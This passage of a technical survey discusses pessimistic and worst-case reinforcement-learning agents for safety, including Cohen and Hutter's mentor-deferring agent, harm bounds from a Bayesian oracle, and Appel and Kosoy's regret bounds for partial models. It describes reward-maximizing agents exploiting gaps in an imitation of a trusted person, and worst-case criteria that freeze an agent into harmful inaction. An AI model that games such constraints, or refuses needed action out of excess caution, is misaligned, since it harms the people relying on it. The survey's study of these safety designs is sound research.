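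*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) uses a similar argument to bound the probability that an action causes harm, and it has the same problem. With a prior of 0.01 on the true theory and 90% confidence, a theory that predicts harm with certainty raises the bound to 1% even if its current probability is only one in 100,000.

The agent is also intractable. The planning algorithm in Cohen and Hutter's appendix goes through every possible future up to a horizon. With two actions, two observations, three reward levels, γ = 0.9 and a precision of 0.1, the horizon is 22 steps and there are more than 10²³ futures. The algorithm's values can also be too pessimistic, because it picks the worst model again at each step, while the agent's definition uses one model for the whole future. Cohen and Hutter accept that the agent is an idealization and hope that better approximations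 to Bayesian reasoning will make something like it practical.

One objection is that the theorem makes the agent safe only if the mentor is. Another is that the performance result doesn't limit how long the agent needs help. Cohen and Hutter answer that no algorithm can have a regret bound in such general environments, because of traps like Hell. Plaut and colleagues add that the performance result compares the agent with the mentor from the agent's current situation, so it ignores any damage the agent has already done.

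A pessimistic agent can do better than one that imitates its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin at every step to choose between a reward of 1 and a reward of ½. For any β, the pessimistic agent learns to take the better action more than half the time, while a perfect imitator would take it only half the time. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that the agent can also outperform human mentors. They expect that people often miss patterns that a careful reasoner would be 99% sure of, and that an agent with β = 0.99 could use those patterns.

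Imitation also has risks. Cohen and colleagues examine agents that maximize reward while staying close to a Bayesian imitation of a trusted person. In a new situation, the imitator must assign some probability to actions the person would never take, and the agent can exploit this. More data reduces the problem very slowly, because simple new situations keep turning up. They suggest staying close to an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure, but this is also intractable, and they could not test it.

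### When the models describe only part of the world

Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent's list of models includes one that is complete and exactly correct. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, consider this unrealistic because the physical world is far more complex than any agent that has to model it. Their models can leave parts of the world unspecified. For each action, a model gives a convex set of probability distributions over what happens next, and the environment may choose a different one each time, even in response to what the agent has done. A household robot could have precise probabilities for how a cup slides across a table but only a broad set of distributions for what the people in the room will do.

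A model counts as true if the environment always stays within its sets, so several models can be true at once. Appel and Kosoy measure regret against the maximin value of a true model, which is the highest expected reward per round that an agent who knew the model could guarantee. Over T rounds, regret is T times this value minus the agent's expected total reward. The regret bounds hold for every true model, so the agent must do nearly as well as the most informative one allows.

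*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) distinguishes this from earlier work on partial models, which compares the learner with the best action for the true environment or the best fixed action in hindsight. For some robust MDPs, regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of a run.

The algorithm first uses a kind of prediction market to estimate how the environment behaves. Each model is a bettor that gains money when the market's forecasts conflict with it, and another bettor gains when the forecasts are too optimistic about reward. The market sets its forecasts to keep the bettors' total wealth constant, so no bettor can keep winning. The algorithm then randomizes over actions so that its observations will help rule out any model under which it would have high regret.

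For robust MDPs with S states, A actions and runs of H steps, total regret over T runs grows at most as

H · √(S³AT)

apart from logarithmic factors, with rewards scaled so that a whole run is worth about 1 at most. Average regret per run therefore tends to zero. With 20 states, 10 actions and 10 steps, bringing it down to 0.1 takes about 800 million runs if we ignore constants and logarithms. An earlier bound grows as T^(2/3), which is worse in the long run. But on the same scale, it is the smaller of the two until T reaches about S⁷A, or 13 billion runs in this case.

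Appel and Kosoy leave open whether any fast algorithm can achieve regret proportional to √T. Their own algorithm is not computationally efficient.

A partial model also gives only a limited guarantee. If the robot's model allows people to do anything, the maximin value may be close to zero, and so the guaranteed return is too. The bound doesn't make learning safe either. The robot can fail on many early runs while its total regret stays within the bound, because each run starts afresh and can lose only a limited amount.

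*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) is a related attempt to put such ideas into practice. Its agents also rank their options by the lowest expectation over a set of models, but each model can include a fixed offset as well as probabilities.

### Do worst-case agents do nothing?

A common worry is that an agent that plans for the worst will do nothing. Gaskett's learner, which never reached its goal on the cliff grid, seems to support this. Under Heger's criterion, doing nothing is the best choice whenever its worst outcome is better than that of every other action.

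Heger's criterion can favor doing nothing even when doing nothing is terrible. Suppose the delivery robot carries medicine for a patient who will die without it, and the designer values the death at −1,000. Staying at the depot gives −1,000 for certain. Both routes have a small risk, at least one in a million, of a crash that would also destroy the robot and give −1,100. The criterion keeps the robot at the depot and lets the patient die, to avoid a small chance of losing the robot too.

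A robust MDP with a reasonable uncertainty set avoids this mistake. If the crash rate on the fast route is at most 5%, taking it guarantees an average of −45.5, far better than −1,000. The criticism that worst-case criteria are useless therefore applies mainly to those that ignore probabilities or use very large uncertainty sets. It can also apply to constraints, since a robot whose owner allows no risk of a crash also stays at the depot.

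In other problems, even Heger's criterion requires action. If liquid flows into Geibel and Wysotzki's tank at a steady rate of 0.8 and the controller leaves the outlet closed, the tank exceeds its limit at the fifth step. Matching the outflow to the inflow keeps the level constant and so has the better worst case.

Cohen and Hutter's agent treats inaction like any other action, so the safety theorem also applies when standing still would cause a new kind of disaster. When every option looks disastrous, the agent hands control to the mentor instead of freezing. But their model assumes that the mentor responds within the same time step. A car at 100 kilometers per hour travels about 140 meters in five seconds, so a driver who needs that long to take over would be too late for many emergencies.

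A very high β could also make the agent defer to the mentor for most of the time it is in use. This may be safe, but it gives little reason to build the agent.
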